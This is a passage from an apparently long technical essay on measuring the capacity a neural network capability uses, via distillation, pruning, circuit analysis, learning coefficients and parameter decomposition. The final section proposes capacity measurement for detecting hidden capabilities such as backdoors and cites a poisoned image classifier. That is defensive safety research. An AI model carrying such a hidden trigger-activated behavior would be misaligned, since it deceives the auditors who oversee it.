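Pruning can find a small network only if it is already part of the large one. Distillation doesn't have this limit. One trains student networks of different sizes to minimize the KL divergence from the large network's predictions on inputs that use the capability, then records the smallest student that reaches the required accuracy. A student doesn't have to compute its answers the same way as the large network.

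Both methods give only an upper limit on the capacity a capability needs. A smaller network may fail because no setting of its weights would work, or because training did not find one that does.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, show how much a student's performance depends on training as well as size. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web text and found that the student's loss follows

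L_S = L_T + c · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor c depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the student would reach by training on text without a teacher, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula predicted the student's loss to within about 1 percent.

Because N and D appear in the same sum, extra data can make up for a smaller student. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expression in brackets is 1/√N + 10/√D, with N in billions of parameters and D in billions of tokens, that it must be at most 1.5 to reach the target loss, and that c stays constant. The smallest student that reaches the target then depends on the data:

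| Training tokens | Smallest student |
|---|---|
| 100 billion | 4 billion parameters |
| 400 billion | 1 billion parameters |
| unlimited | 0.44 billion parameters |

The target is the same in every row, so only the last row describes what the network needs. That limit applies only to one architecture and one way of training.

As the teacher improves, the student's loss falls at first but eventually rises, an effect known as the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues attribute it to a difference in learning ability between teacher and student, which includes both what the student can represent and how well training can optimize it. A small student that fails with a very strong teacher might therefore succeed with a weaker one, so a careful measurement would use several teachers. With enough data or computing power, training on ordinary text matched or beat distillation at every student size,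 so the smallest student that succeeds through distillation is not necessarily the smallest network that can be trained to do the task, even with the same architecture.

These experiments measured loss on general text, so the constants for a single capability could be quite different. The required size might also level off once the student has learned a rule.

### A task that networks can hold but not find

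Michaud and colleagues built a task that separates what a network can represent from what training can find. The task uses parity, meaning whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. Each input has 64 task bits and 4 control bits, and each control bit is assigned its own four task bits. If only one control bit is on, the network has to give the parity of that bit's four task bits. If all four are on, it has to give the parity of all 16 assigned bits.

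Of 40 networks trained on the 16-bit task alone, none had learned it after 2 billion examples. Of 40 trained on an equal mixture of the 16-bit task and its four parts, 27 learned the 16-bit task, usually within 200 million examples, only a fifth of which were of that task. The successful networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons and 25,602 parameters, and they had learned all five tasks. A researcher who had trained such networks on the 16-bit task alone would have concluded that they were too small.

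The mixture may help partly because the networks compute the four small parities in the first hidden layer and combine them in the second. Networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly and less often than the deeper ones. Of 40 such networks, 19 learned the 16-bit task, and 16 of 40 did when the layer was wide enough to match the deeper networks' parameter count. But these shallow networks still learned faster from the mixture than from the 16-bit task alone, so combining the parts in a later layer can't fully explain the speedup.

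Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the task is contrived, and nobody knows how common such strong effects are in ordinary data. But the task shows that we can greatly overestimate the size a capability needs if we train small networks only on that capability. A large general network may have learned the simpler skills that make the capability learnable, which is a reason to start from that network and prune it.

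### Pruning networks that share their neurons

For pruning, Michaud and colleagues used a version of the task with 18 task bits and six control bits. The control bits formed two families of three, and each family had its own 9-bit task. They trained networks on both families and then pruned them to keep one 9-bit task, here called P, without regard for the other, Q. P requires none of the bits that Q uses.

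Removing neurons quickly lowered accuracy on P, but much smaller networks recovered when they were trained for another 1,000 steps on P. In some networks, pruning as far as P allowed also destroyed Q. In others, part of Q was still recoverable, so the neurons that P needed had also preserved some of Q. The outcome varied with the random seed, which sets the starting weights, even though the tasks were the same, so the overlap was a property of the particular network and not of the two tasks. One possible cause of the overlap is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

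The size they measured was not fixed either. Michaud and colleagues trained one of the networks for 10,000 steps on P with an added penalty, known as group lasso:

R = Σ √(sum of the squared weights in g), summed over all groups g

Shrinking a large group lowers the penalty only slightly, but setting a group to zero removes its penalty entirely, so training tends to move the computation into fewer neurons. After this training, the network could be pruned further while keeping P, and Q was no longer recoverable at any size. The first pruned network was therefore larger than P needed. Because the penalty rearranges the network before the measurement, it makes pruning a better measure of the capacity a capability needs but a worse measure of the capacity it occupies.

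### Even digits and Python

Michaud and colleagues then compared pruning with distillation on more natural tasks. They started from a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and wanted a small network that could classify only even digits, with at least 97 percent accuracy. For each method, they plotted the number of neurons against the number of training examples needed to reach that accuracy.

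Pruning did better than distillation and training from scratch over the whole range. With fewer than 25 hidden neurons, only pruning could reliably reach 97 percent. The networks all had the same basic design, so a researcher who relied on distillation would have set the upper limit on the size needed too high. Pruning quickly to the final size, letting accuracy collapse, and then retraining usually worked best.

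They found a similar pattern for predicting Python code. They removed neurons and residual-stream dimensions from Llama-3.2-1B, then trained the remaining network on Python. They also trained networks of nine sizes from scratch, with and without a larger Llama model as a teacher. At a given size, the pruned networks needed much less new data than the networks trained from scratch to reach the same loss.

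This comparison doesn't count the data used to train Llama-3.2-1B. It is fair to someone who already has the model, but it doesn't show that pruning finds smaller networks than unlimited training from scratch would. Michaud and colleagues also used the same training settings for networks of different sizes, and they say that all their models probably perform below the best possible level on Python.

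### When random pruning works as well

In the Python experiment, the choice of which parts to remove hardly mattered after retraining. Michaud and colleagues compared deleting the lowest-scoring parts with deleting the same number at random. Deleting by score gave a lower loss before retraining, but the gap closed as training went on. In one comparison, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual-stream dimensions. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the network pruned by score had returned to the original model's loss of about 1.3 nats, and the randomly pruned network was at 1.301.

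If Llama-3.2-1B had a separate set of Python neurons, random pruning should have destroyed about half of them, and the scored version should have kept a lasting advantage unless training could easily replace what was lost. Michaud and colleagues take the result as evidence that the features relevant to Python are spread widely over the network. If so, it would be meaningful to report how many neurons are enough for the capability, but not which ones.

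There are at least two other explanations. The linear estimates for residual-stream dimensions were almost unrelated to the true effects, so the scoring may have been too inaccurate to locate the capability even if it is localized. Retraining may also have rebuilt whatever random pruning destroyed. If the batches were the size that Michaud and colleagues give for their other Python runs, 5,365 steps amount to about 350 million tokens, enough to teach a network a lot of Python.

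Python is also a very broad capability. Code contains English comments, names, arithmetic and several kinds of nested structure, so a large part of a language model is probably useful for it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a narrower skill, such as closing a quotation mark, is localized.

### Evidence that skills have locations

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, found very small regions for skills that a model learns in fine-tuning. They took a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version and built a hybrid:

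w_graft = γ · w_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) · w_pretrained

where γ is 1 for the weights in the chosen region and 0 for all others. For RoBERTa on tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, a region with at most 0.01 percent of the weights, fewer than 8,500, was enough to give over 95 percent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. No retraining was necessary. When they fine-tuned one model on eight datasets together, the regions for different tasks hardly overlapped, and similar tasks overlapped somewhat more. Grafting the regions for a group of tasks kept about 70 percent of the gains on those tasks and did little for unrelated ones.

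The region is small partly because the model still relies on the pretrained weights outside it. When Panigrahi and colleagues set those weights to zero instead of their pretrained values, the model failed even with 90 percent of its weights in the region. Grafting therefore measures how many weights must change to add the capability to the pretrained model, rather than how many the capability uses in total.

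The location also depends on how the model learned the task. After fine-tuning on a single task with AdamW, a variant of Adam, they found no small region that worked. Adding a penalty on the total change in the weights restored such a region. With several tasks at once, AdamW produced separate regions without the penalty, and they speculate that learning several tasks encourages a network to keep the tasks apart.

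Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Capability Localization* that individual facts have no fixed location, but that capabilities, meaning what many examples of a task have in common, can be traced to particular neurons. The neurons their method selected on grade-school mathematics overlapped by 96.42 percent. Christ and colleagues had similarly found that about 95 percent of their mathematics weights stayed the same when they chose different examples.

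A high overlap shows that the selection is repeatable, but a method that always picked the largest weights would be repeatable too. Changing the selected parts gives better evidence. Huang and colleagues report that the neurons they selected can improve performance across datasets. Christ and colleagues multiplied their mathematics weights by a factor slightly above 1, and scores on grade-school mathematics rose by 4 to 17 percent, with little effect on other tests. However, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a transformer can hold the same information in many components, and that finding one important location doesn't explain how the network does the task.

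### Circuits in sparse transformers

The most direct evidence for small, separable capabilities comes from the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, whose circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of comparable dense models. The capabilities tested were much narrower than Python as a whole. In each of 20 tasks, the model chose between two possible next tokens, such as one or two brackets to close a list.

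The researchers gave every node (a single neuron, attention channel, or connection point to the residual stream) an adjustable mask that either kept the node or fixed it at its average activity. Rather than rank nodes by a one-time score, they trained the masks to minimize both the task loss and the number of nodes kept, leaving the weights unchanged. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent.

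Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test. When they removed the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task fell severely. The circuits were therefore sufficient and contained parts the model needed, whereas the heads that Bair and colleagues found were only critical.

The nodes in a circuit can also be useful for other things. In the circuit that closes quotation marks, the two neurons and two attention channels that matter most have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, six channels have 283 connections. Because the bracket circuit averages over the text so far, the researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes in long lists. The model made these mistakes even without pruning, and so did similarly capable dense models. This suggests that pruning found a mechanism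 the whole model uses, not one that works only when the rest of the network is absent.

The sparse models don't show how a dense model does the same tasks. Increasing the number of parameters while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the model better, so a circuit's size depends on how much room the network has to keep its computations separate. Training sparse models takes 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than training dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues are unsure whether more complex behavior would have simple circuits.

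Making an ordinary network sparse after training doesn't have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) measured circuits for recognizing different kinds of images in vision transformers. The circuits contained 7.3 percent of the attention heads and MLP neurons in the dense model, and 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more in the pruned versions. Models with 90 percent of their weights removed had almost no accuracy, yet their circuits were about as large as those of models with 70 percent removed. Circuit size therefore measures a capability only if one also checks that the model still has it.

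### When retraining teaches the capability again

Pruning without retraining tends to overestimate the size needed, because the remaining weights are still adjusted to work with the deleted ones. Retraining corrects this, but it can also teach the capability again. In the extreme case, deleting everything a network has learned and retraining it for long enough would measure how small a network can learn the task from scratch. That size is a valid upper limit on the capacity the capability needs, but it gives no information about the original network.

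One control is to give an untrained network of the same shape the same retraining. If it stays at chance while the pruned network recovers, the pruned network must have kept something useful. Michaud and colleagues retrained their parity networks for only 1,000 steps, about 5 million examples, which they say is too few to learn the 9-bit task from scratch. The 40 failed networks make this plausible, but their task was harder, with 16 relevant bits out of 64 rather than 9 out of 18. Running the control on the 9-bit task would show whether the claim is right. For Python, they also trained networks from scratch, and the pruned ones recovered much faster, which shows that some of the original learning survived.

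If a pruned model relearns Python faster than a network starting from random weights, that doesn't show that what survived pruning was specific to Python. The model might have lost its Python but kept its English, and the English could still help it relearn. Testing this would require a second model that had learned everything except the capability in question, and pruning and retraining both models in the same way. This takes a lot of compute for a language model but is easy for networks as small as those in the parity experiments.

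Comparing a selectively pruned network with a randomly pruned one tests whether it matters which parts are removed. But if both recover equally well after retraining, the comparison doesn't show whether they kept the capability or learned it again. Recording the loss before retraining and at several points during it gives more information than the final loss alone.

A cleaner test for memorized facts is to retrain the pruned network on half of a list of random facts and test it on the other half. Since the facts don't follow from one another, any recovery on the second half must come from information that survived pruning. This test doesn't work for a rule, because the network can learn the rule from one half and apply it to the other.

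Choosing which parts to keep can add information even when no weight changes. Specifying 8,500 of 85 million weights, as in the largest grafted region, takes about 125,000 bits. Panigrahi and colleagues used the task's training data to choose the weights, and Gao and colleagues also trained their masks on the task. In principle, a search over enough subsets could find one that performs a simple task by chance. One can check for this by running the same search on a network with random weights.

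One could also report how much retraining the pruned network needed, alongside its size. The excess description length from the previous section measures this as the number of bits a network absorbs from its training examples. Suppose an untrained network absorbs a million bits while learning a task. A pruned network of the same size that recovers after absorbing 1,000 bits has probably kept most of what the task requires, while one that absorbs 900,000 bits has mostly relearned the task.

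## Do the costs of capabilities and subnetworks add up?

Suppose one pruned network can still do arithmetic with half of the original's weights, and another can still handle French with half. The two capabilities don't necessarily take up the whole original network, because both could rely on the same half. We need to check whether capacity adds up across several capabilities in one network, and also across several components that serve one capability, since it can fail to add up for different reasons in each case.

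### Several capabilities in one network

In the four-weight network, capability A constrains two directions, B constrains two, and together they constrain three. Whichever capability we count first accounts for two directions, and the other adds only one. The total is the same in either order, but each capability's share depends on the order. The overlap can also differ between networks trained on the same tasks, as it did in the parity networks of Michaud and colleagues.

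The costs of two capabilities can add even when the capabilities share weights. Suppose one capability requires w₁ + w₂ = 2 and another requires w₁ − w₂ = 0. Both depend on both weights, but each constrains only one direction, and together they constrain two. More generally, Ji and colleagues prove that the LLC is half the number of requirements on the weights if those requirements are independent, meaning that a small change in the weights can violate any one of them and leave the others satisfied. The costs of A and B don't add because both capabilities require w₂ = 1.

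LLCs also add when the losses depend on separate weights, even if they aren't quadratic. The Bayesian integral then splits into a product of one factor per group of weights, and the factors' exponents add. For example, w₁⁴ has an LLC of 1/4 and w₂² has an LLC of 1/2, so w₁⁴ + w₂² has an LLC of 3/4.

It is harder to say what happens when capabilities share weights and the loss isn't quadratic. Algebraic geometers study a closely related quantity over the complex numbers, the log canonical threshold. *Mobile Product and Zariski decomposition* (2013) quotes the rule that these thresholds add for separate variables, and *Log canonical thresholds on varieties with bounded singularities* (2010) proves that with shared variables the joint threshold is at most the sum. One might expect the LLC to obey the same limit, but network weights are real numbers, and there the limit can fail. Take four weights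 s, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and two capabilities with the losses

s² and (s − x₁² − x₂² − x₃²)²

Each loss has an LLC of 1/2 because it imposes one constraint. To keep both losses below ε, s must lie within about √ε of zero and the three x's within about ε^(1/4) of zero. The volume is then proportional to ε^(1/2) · ε^(3/4) = ε^(5/4), so the joint LLC is 5/4, which is more than the sum of the two separate LLCs, 1. Over the complex numbers, x₁² + x₂² + x₃² can be zero when the x's are not all zero, for example at (1, i, 0), so the x's have more freedom and the limit holds.

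Many weight settings preserve each of these two capabilities on its own, but few preserve both. Although it is unclear how often this happens in trained networks, the example shows that the joint LLC can exceed the sum of the separate LLCs.

Description lengths behave better. They obey a chain rule, which holds up to a small logarithmic term:

length of A and B together = length of A + length of B given A

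For the four-weight network, this gives the same 10 + 5 = 15 bits as before. The joint length can't exceed the sum of the separate lengths by more than a few bits, because one can always write one description after the other. Weights can't be combined this way, because a single setting of them has to produce both capabilities. The joint LLC can therefore exceed the sum of the separate LLCs.

### Several components in one capability

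Now consider one capability and several components. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, its output should be 1, and its loss is the squared error. Three ways of combining the weights give quite different results:

| Output | Trained a and b | LLC of either alone | Joint LLC | Loss after removing either | Loss after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
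| a × b | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| a + b − ab | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

For the output a + b, the loss is (u + v)², where u and v are the changes in the weights a and b. If b is frozen, any change in a alters the output, so a appears constrained, and the same is true of b if a is frozen. Each weight therefore has an LLC of 1/2 when measured separately, for a total of 1. The joint LLC is only 1/2 because the loss constrains only the sum of the two weights.

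Adding up separate ablation effects underestimates the joint effect here, whereas adding up LLCs overestimates the joint LLC. Removing either weight raises the loss by 1/4, so the separate effects sum to 1/2, but removing both raises the loss by 1. Both errors grow with the number of parts. If eight equal weights add up to 1, their separate LLCs sum to 4, eight times the joint LLC of 1/2. Removing one of them raises the loss by 1/64, so the separate effects sum to 1/8, an eighth of the joint effect.

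Both errors come from leaving the other components in place. Estimating the LLC of one component holds the others fixed, so they can't change to compensate, and the component looks more constrained than it is. Ablating a component makes it look less important than it is, because the others still work and most of the output survives.

The errors can also go in the same direction. If the output is a × b, the parts work in series and removing either one destroys the output, so the separate ablations overcount too. If the output is a + b − ab, each weight backs up the other, and both separate measures are zero.

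Ji and colleagues prove that, for quadratic losses, the joint LLC estimate for a group of components is at most the sum of the separate estimates, with equality only if the Fisher matrix entries linking the components are all zero. The proof doesn't cover a + b − ab, whose loss, u²v², has no quadratic part.

The size of the shortfall depends on the threshold z. For (u + v)², half of MacKay's count gives:

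| Threshold z | Sum of separate estimates | Joint estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.499 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.0196 | 0.0192 | 2% |

The two weights overlap completely in both rows. But when every eigenvalue is far below z, the estimate mostly reflects the Fisher trace, which is always additive over components. A nearly additive estimate is therefore evidence of little overlap only if the threshold is low enough.

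### Eight attention heads in Pythia-1B

The eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B provide a test on a real network. On the bracket task described earlier, Ji and colleagues estimated the LLC of each head alone and of all eight together. They also removed the heads one at a time and all at once, and measured how far the model's score for the correct closing bracket fell relative to its score for a fixed wrong one, a difference they call the contrast.

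| Training step | Joint LLC estimate | Sum of eight estimates | Fall in contrast, all removed | Sum of eight separate falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 143,000 | 3.90 | 4.14 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At the end of training, the joint LLC estimate was 5.8 percent below the sum, well outside the sampling error. The gaps at the two earlier checkpoints were about 2 percent and could be noise. On natural text with brackets, the joint estimate was within 0.7 percent of the sum at all three checkpoints.

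The effects of the ablations were far from additive in the middle of training. At step 32,000, removing all eight heads together reduced the model's contrast of 3.55 by about four fifths, while the effects of removing each head separately summed to almost zero. Some of the separate removals slightly raised the contrast, but this cancellation explains only a little of the difference, since the absolute values sum to only 0.46. If the heads had contributed additively to the contrast, the separate effects would have summed to the joint effect, so the later layers must respond nonlinearly to the loss of several heads.

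The two gaps also appeared at different times. The ablations were most redundant at step 32,000, when the LLC estimates were almost additive. By the end of training, the ablations were close to additive, but the LLC estimates had their largest shortfall. Across training, changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects (measured as KL divergences), but at only 0.03 with changes in the joint fall in contrast. The summed geometry of single heads is therefore a poor predictor of what the group does.

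The 5.8 percent shortfall probably understates the overlap between the heads, because Ji and colleagues used the same high threshold (0.1) as in their comparison with single ablations. At that threshold, even complete overlap produces only a small shortfall. Repeating the comparison at a threshold of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶ would be a much better test.

The joint ablation effect also depends on what replaces the heads' outputs. On another sample of bracket strings at the end of training, setting the outputs of all eight heads to zero lowered the contrast by 1.78. Replacing each output with its average at that position lowered it by only 0.14, so most of the group's contribution on these strings was the same for every string. On natural text, the same two interventions lowered the contrast by 2.28 and 1.69, so the heads' response to the particular input mattered much more.

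### Can pairs predict the interactions?

Measuring every group of components is impossible, since 144 components form about 10⁴³ groups. There are only 10,296 pairs, so it would be useful if some local measurement of pairs could predict which components act together.

Ji and colleagues tried this with a quantity they call interaction curvature. To measure it, they scaled the outputs of two components slightly up or down at the same time and isolated the part of the model's response that neither component could have produced alone. They then compared it with the nonadditive part of the effect of fully ablating both components, after subtracting the interaction that would appear even if the components contributed independently to the model's scores.

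They followed 43 pairs from the bracket circuit and 43 control pairs of the same types through training. After adjusting for the Fisher matrix, the loss and the training step, the median correlation between the two quantities was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three independent samples of bracket strings, compared with about 0.05 for the control pairs. The association for the circuit pairs was repeatable but far too weak to replace joint ablations.

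Ordinary curvature, as measured by the Fisher matrix, doesn't determine how strongly two components interact. Ji and colleagues construct a family of models that have the same predictions and the same Fisher matrix at the trained weights, but in which the interaction between two components can be arbitrarily strong. Any count based on that matrix is therefore the same for all of these models.

### Features that share dimensions

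In superposition, features outnumber dimensions, so overlap is the normal case. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a share for each feature that takes the overlap into account. Let Wᵢ be the vector that a layer uses to represent feature i. The capacity of the feature is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The top of the fraction depends on the length of the feature's own vector, and the bottom also includes interference from the others. A feature whose vector is perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1, and a feature the layer doesn't represent has a capacity of 0.

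Two features represented by 1 and −1 in a single dimension each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Reading the first feature back out of the layer gives x₁ − x₂, and if the features are independent and have equal variance, half of the variance of this readout comes from x₁. Doubling the length of the first vector changes the capacities to 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, have a capacity of 2/3 each.

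In all these examples, the shares add up to the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed this number, but it can be lower. For example, two features that point the same way in a plane have a capacity of 1/2 each, which leaves one dimension unused.

These shares can't double-count a dimension, but they depend on what else the layer represents. Scherlis and colleagues studied a toy model that has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its features, where the weights set each feature's importance. The loss is lowest when a little more capacity would reduce it equally for every feature that shares a dimension. Very important features get a full dimension, and unimportant ones get nothing. With sparse inputs, where most features are zero most of the time, six equally important features in three dimensions get half a dimension each. Adding six more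 features of the same importance would reduce each share to a quarter. If one of the original six were instead at least 2.5 times as important as each of the other five, it would get a full dimension.

A feature's share therefore measures how the network divided a limited resource among competing features, not a fixed amount that the feature needs. The definition also covers only how one layer represents features, and it requires knowing the features in advance. The weights that compute a feature or use it afterwards enter the formula only through the vectors.

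### How many computations fit in one set of weights?

A layer can represent far more features than it can compute with. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that compute many logical ANDs at once, each of which is on when two particular inputs are both on. Representing the results of m ANDs can take as few as about log m neurons. Adler and Shavit prove that computing them takes at least about √(m log m) neurons and m log m bits of parameters. A network with n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n ANDs, so doubling the neurons raises this limit roughly fourfold.

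The lower limit comes from counting. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 possible pairs, so there are about 4,950¹⁰⁰ possible tasks that assign a different pair to each of 100 outputs. If one architecture can perform every one of these tasks by changing only its parameters, each task needs its own parameter setting. The parameters must therefore hold at least log₂(4,950¹⁰⁰), or about 1,230 bits, which is a little over 12 bits per AND. The argument doesn't depend on the activation function or the network's connections. A more careful version allows the network to be wrong on a fixed fraction of its inputs.

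Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit, using about √m · log m neurons. They assign each AND a random set of neurons, called its code, and send both of the AND's inputs to that set. Each neuron fires only if it receives both inputs. Codes overlap in a few neurons, which creates noise, but averaging over a whole code suppresses it. The construction requires that only a few features are on at once, and the network's size grows exponentially with the number that can be on.

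These results suggest that the amounts of capacity that unrelated computations occupy add up, at least when measured in bits, even when the computations share all their neurons. The number of bits each AND needs also rises slowly with the size of the task, because there are more pairs to choose from.

The counting argument covers almost all choices of pairs, but it can't show that any particular choice needs many bits. For example, if each output is the AND of an input and its neighbour, a short rule describes the whole task and far fewer bits are enough. Adler and Shavit's result therefore limits how far one can compress a large collection of arbitrary computations. It doesn't give the minimum capacity needed for a particular capability such as arithmetic, which would be the most useful limit here.

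Trained networks may also be far from the limit. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trains a toy network on a similar task with many ANDs and notes that the network doesn't approach Adler and Shavit's limits, because the experiment restricts the number of neurons but allows plenty of parameters.

### Whole circuits in superposition

*Circuits in Superposition*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the idea from single ANDs to whole networks. It argues that one can pack many small networks into a large one as long as only a few of them are active on any input, and that the number that fit depends on the number of weights, not the number of neurons. Some of the original mathematics was wrong, because the noise would have grown too much from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects it and reaches a similar conclusion. If the large network has D neurons per layer, each small one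 has d, and at most z of them are active at once, then the number that fit is at most about

T = D² / (z²d²)

up to logarithmic factors. Each neuron of a small network is copied into several neurons of the large one, and two small networks share at most one of the neurons assigned to any given position. The main source of noise is indirect. Active circuits leak a little signal into inactive ones, which then leak it back in the next layer.

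For a large network 10,000 neurons wide and small circuits 10 neurons wide, with five active at once, the formula gives 40,000 circuits, compared with 1,000 if each circuit had its own neurons. Each layer of a small circuit has 100 weights but takes up about 2,500 of the 100 million weights in a layer of the large network. The capacity a circuit takes up in this construction therefore depends on both the circuit and how many others may be active at the same time.

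The constants matter a lot in practice. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the corrected construction on a network with weights set by hand to perform many small rotations. It works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, which means the small circuits together have less than 0.4 percent as many weights as the large network. Superposition requires T to be larger than D/d, so the large network has to be more than 250 times as wide as each circuit before there is any gain. This leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough for a laptop. If the same limit applied to the example above, about 4,000 circuits would fit instead of 40,000. A better construction, or training, might fit more.

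*Circuits in Superposition* also argues from information theory that the description length of the large network can't be less than the sum of the small networks' description lengths. By the chain rule, this is true only if the small networks have nothing in common. For example, two copies of the same network take hardly more bits to describe than one. The sequel adds that if some circuits use the outputs of others, the total must also include the bits that describe these connections.

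Under superposition, the number of neurons a circuit uses is therefore a poor measure of how much of the network's capacity it occupies. In the constructions above, the circuits' neuron counts add up to many times the number of neurons in the network, while their weight or bit counts add up to a figure much closer to the network's total.

### Averaging over orders

One can divide a joint cost among capabilities by averaging the cost each one adds over all the orders in which they could be counted. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. In the four-weight network, A adds 2 directions when counted first and 1 when counted second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. B's is also 1.5, and the two add up to the joint cost of 3. Shapley values always add up to the joint cost, however many capabilities there are.

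The method also works for components. In the network with the output a + b − ab, each weight adds nothing to the joint LLC if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second. Each weight therefore gets the average, 1/4, whereas measuring the weights separately gave zero for each.

The method's main weakness is that the shares depend on the list of capabilities. Suppose we add a capability C that requires only w₂ = 1. The network is the same and the joint cost is still 3, but three capabilities now share w₂, so the Shapley value of A falls from 1.5 to 1.33. Nobody has a complete list of what a language model can do, and there is no natural rule for whether addition and subtraction count as one capability or two.

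The method also requires a lot of computation, because twenty capabilities have more than a million combinations, each with its own joint cost. Sampling the orders at random reduces the work, but each capability's added cost is still a difference between two estimates, which makes the errors large. If two joint costs are both about 1,000 directions and each estimate has an independent error of 2 percent, the error in the difference is about 28 directions, too large to detect a capability that added 10.

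Ji and colleagues used Shapley values to divide changes in a component's Fisher trace among three groups of weights, which takes only eight combinations. Some shares were negative. For the rise late in training, for example, the median share for a component's own weights was −23 percent. Negative shares make sense for a change but would be hard to interpret as amounts of occupied capacity. They can't occur when we divide pinned directions among capabilities, because adding a requirement never frees a direction.

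Instead of the average, it may be more useful to report both the capacity a capability uses by itself and the extra capacity it uses when added after everything else. For A these are 2 and 1, which match the sizes of the sufficient and exclusive sets of weights from the previous section. The second number is how many directions would become free if the network no longer had to do A. For quadratic losses, if we measure capacity by counting pinned directions, every other order gives a number between these two. For a language model, one could approximate "everything else" by the training data without the examples that use the capability, though finding all of those examples would be difficult.

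### Splitting the weights into parts

Another approach is to look for parts of the network whose costs do add up. Attention heads and neurons are convenient to measure, but they may not be the parts the network's computation uses.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts that must add up to the trained weights. Each part is a full set of values for the network's weights, most of which can be zero. The paper defines the network's mechanisms as the parts that give the shortest description of its behavior per input, averaged over the training data. Each part should therefore be as simple as possible, and as few parts as possible should be needed for any one input.

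To find such parts, the method uses gradients to estimate which ones matter for an input. It then runs the network with only the most important parts and trains them to reproduce the original output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps the three requirements but finds which parts matter for an input by removing random combinations of them, wholly or partly.

In the four-weight network with trained weights (1, 1, 1, 0), a natural decomposition has one part for each of w₁, w₂ and w₃. Inputs for A need the parts for w₁ and w₂, and inputs for B need those for w₂ and w₃. The costs of the three parts add up to 3. The costs of A and B still don't add up, but the decomposition shows that they share w₂, which it keeps as a separate part instead of dividing between them.

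The result depends on the data. If we merged w₁ and w₂ into one part, we would name one fewer part for inputs that use A, but we would include w₁ unnecessarily for inputs that use B. If inputs that use B were rare enough, merging would make the description shorter on average. A decomposition of a language model trained mostly on English text could therefore merge mechanisms that would stay separate on a more balanced dataset.

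The earlier methods worked mainly on toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stronger version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, each the product of a column and a row. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but a rank-one matrix of that size takes only 2,000 numbers to describe. A weight matrix can be split into more of these pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms in superposition.

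Their method chooses the most harmful removals rather than random ones. If an input supposedly doesn't need certain pieces, removing any combination of them, fully or partially, must preserve the output. This accounts for backups that separate ablations miss. In the network with the output a + b − ab, the requirement prevents us from calling both weights unnecessary, but it doesn't determine which one to keep. The other weight would look unused even though it holds a working copy of the capability, so a size measured this way could be smaller than the occupied capacity.

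Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pieces in attention layers typically span several heads. If so, adding up costs head by head, as in the experiment on Pythia-1B, can count one mechanism several times. They also found the pieces easy to interpret, and used them to manually edit how the model predicts emotions. This is better evidence that the pieces are real than a low reconstruction error would be. However, they acknowledge that it is persuasive only if one already accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

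One could use a decomposition to measure how much capacity a capability occupies by adding up the description lengths of all the pieces the network needs to process the capability's inputs, counting each piece once. The total would depend on how the decomposition was trained, so one should check that it stays about the same across random seeds. It would also leave out interactions between pieces. The pieces sum to the trained weights by construction, but the network is nonlinear, so their effects on the output need not add up in any simple way.

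## Could a capacity measurement reveal a capability nobody tested for?

Evaluators usually find a capability by testing for it, so they miss whatever they don't think to test. Measuring capacity seems to offer a way around this:

1. Every capability uses some of a network's capacity.
2. Researchers can measure how much capacity the network uses in total.
3. They can measure how much the known capabilities use, and subtract it.
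4. If anything is left over, the network has a capability that nobody has found.

Scherlis and Belrose hope that estimates of local volume will eventually help detect unwanted hidden behavior, including backdoors (behaviors that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger). Their poisoned image classifier gives some support for this, since it had a smaller volume than its normal twin even on clean images. But the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, and fell below its twin only after about 30,000 steps. An auditor usually has one finished network and no twin to compare it with, and so has to rely on the subtraction.

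### What the subtraction leaves

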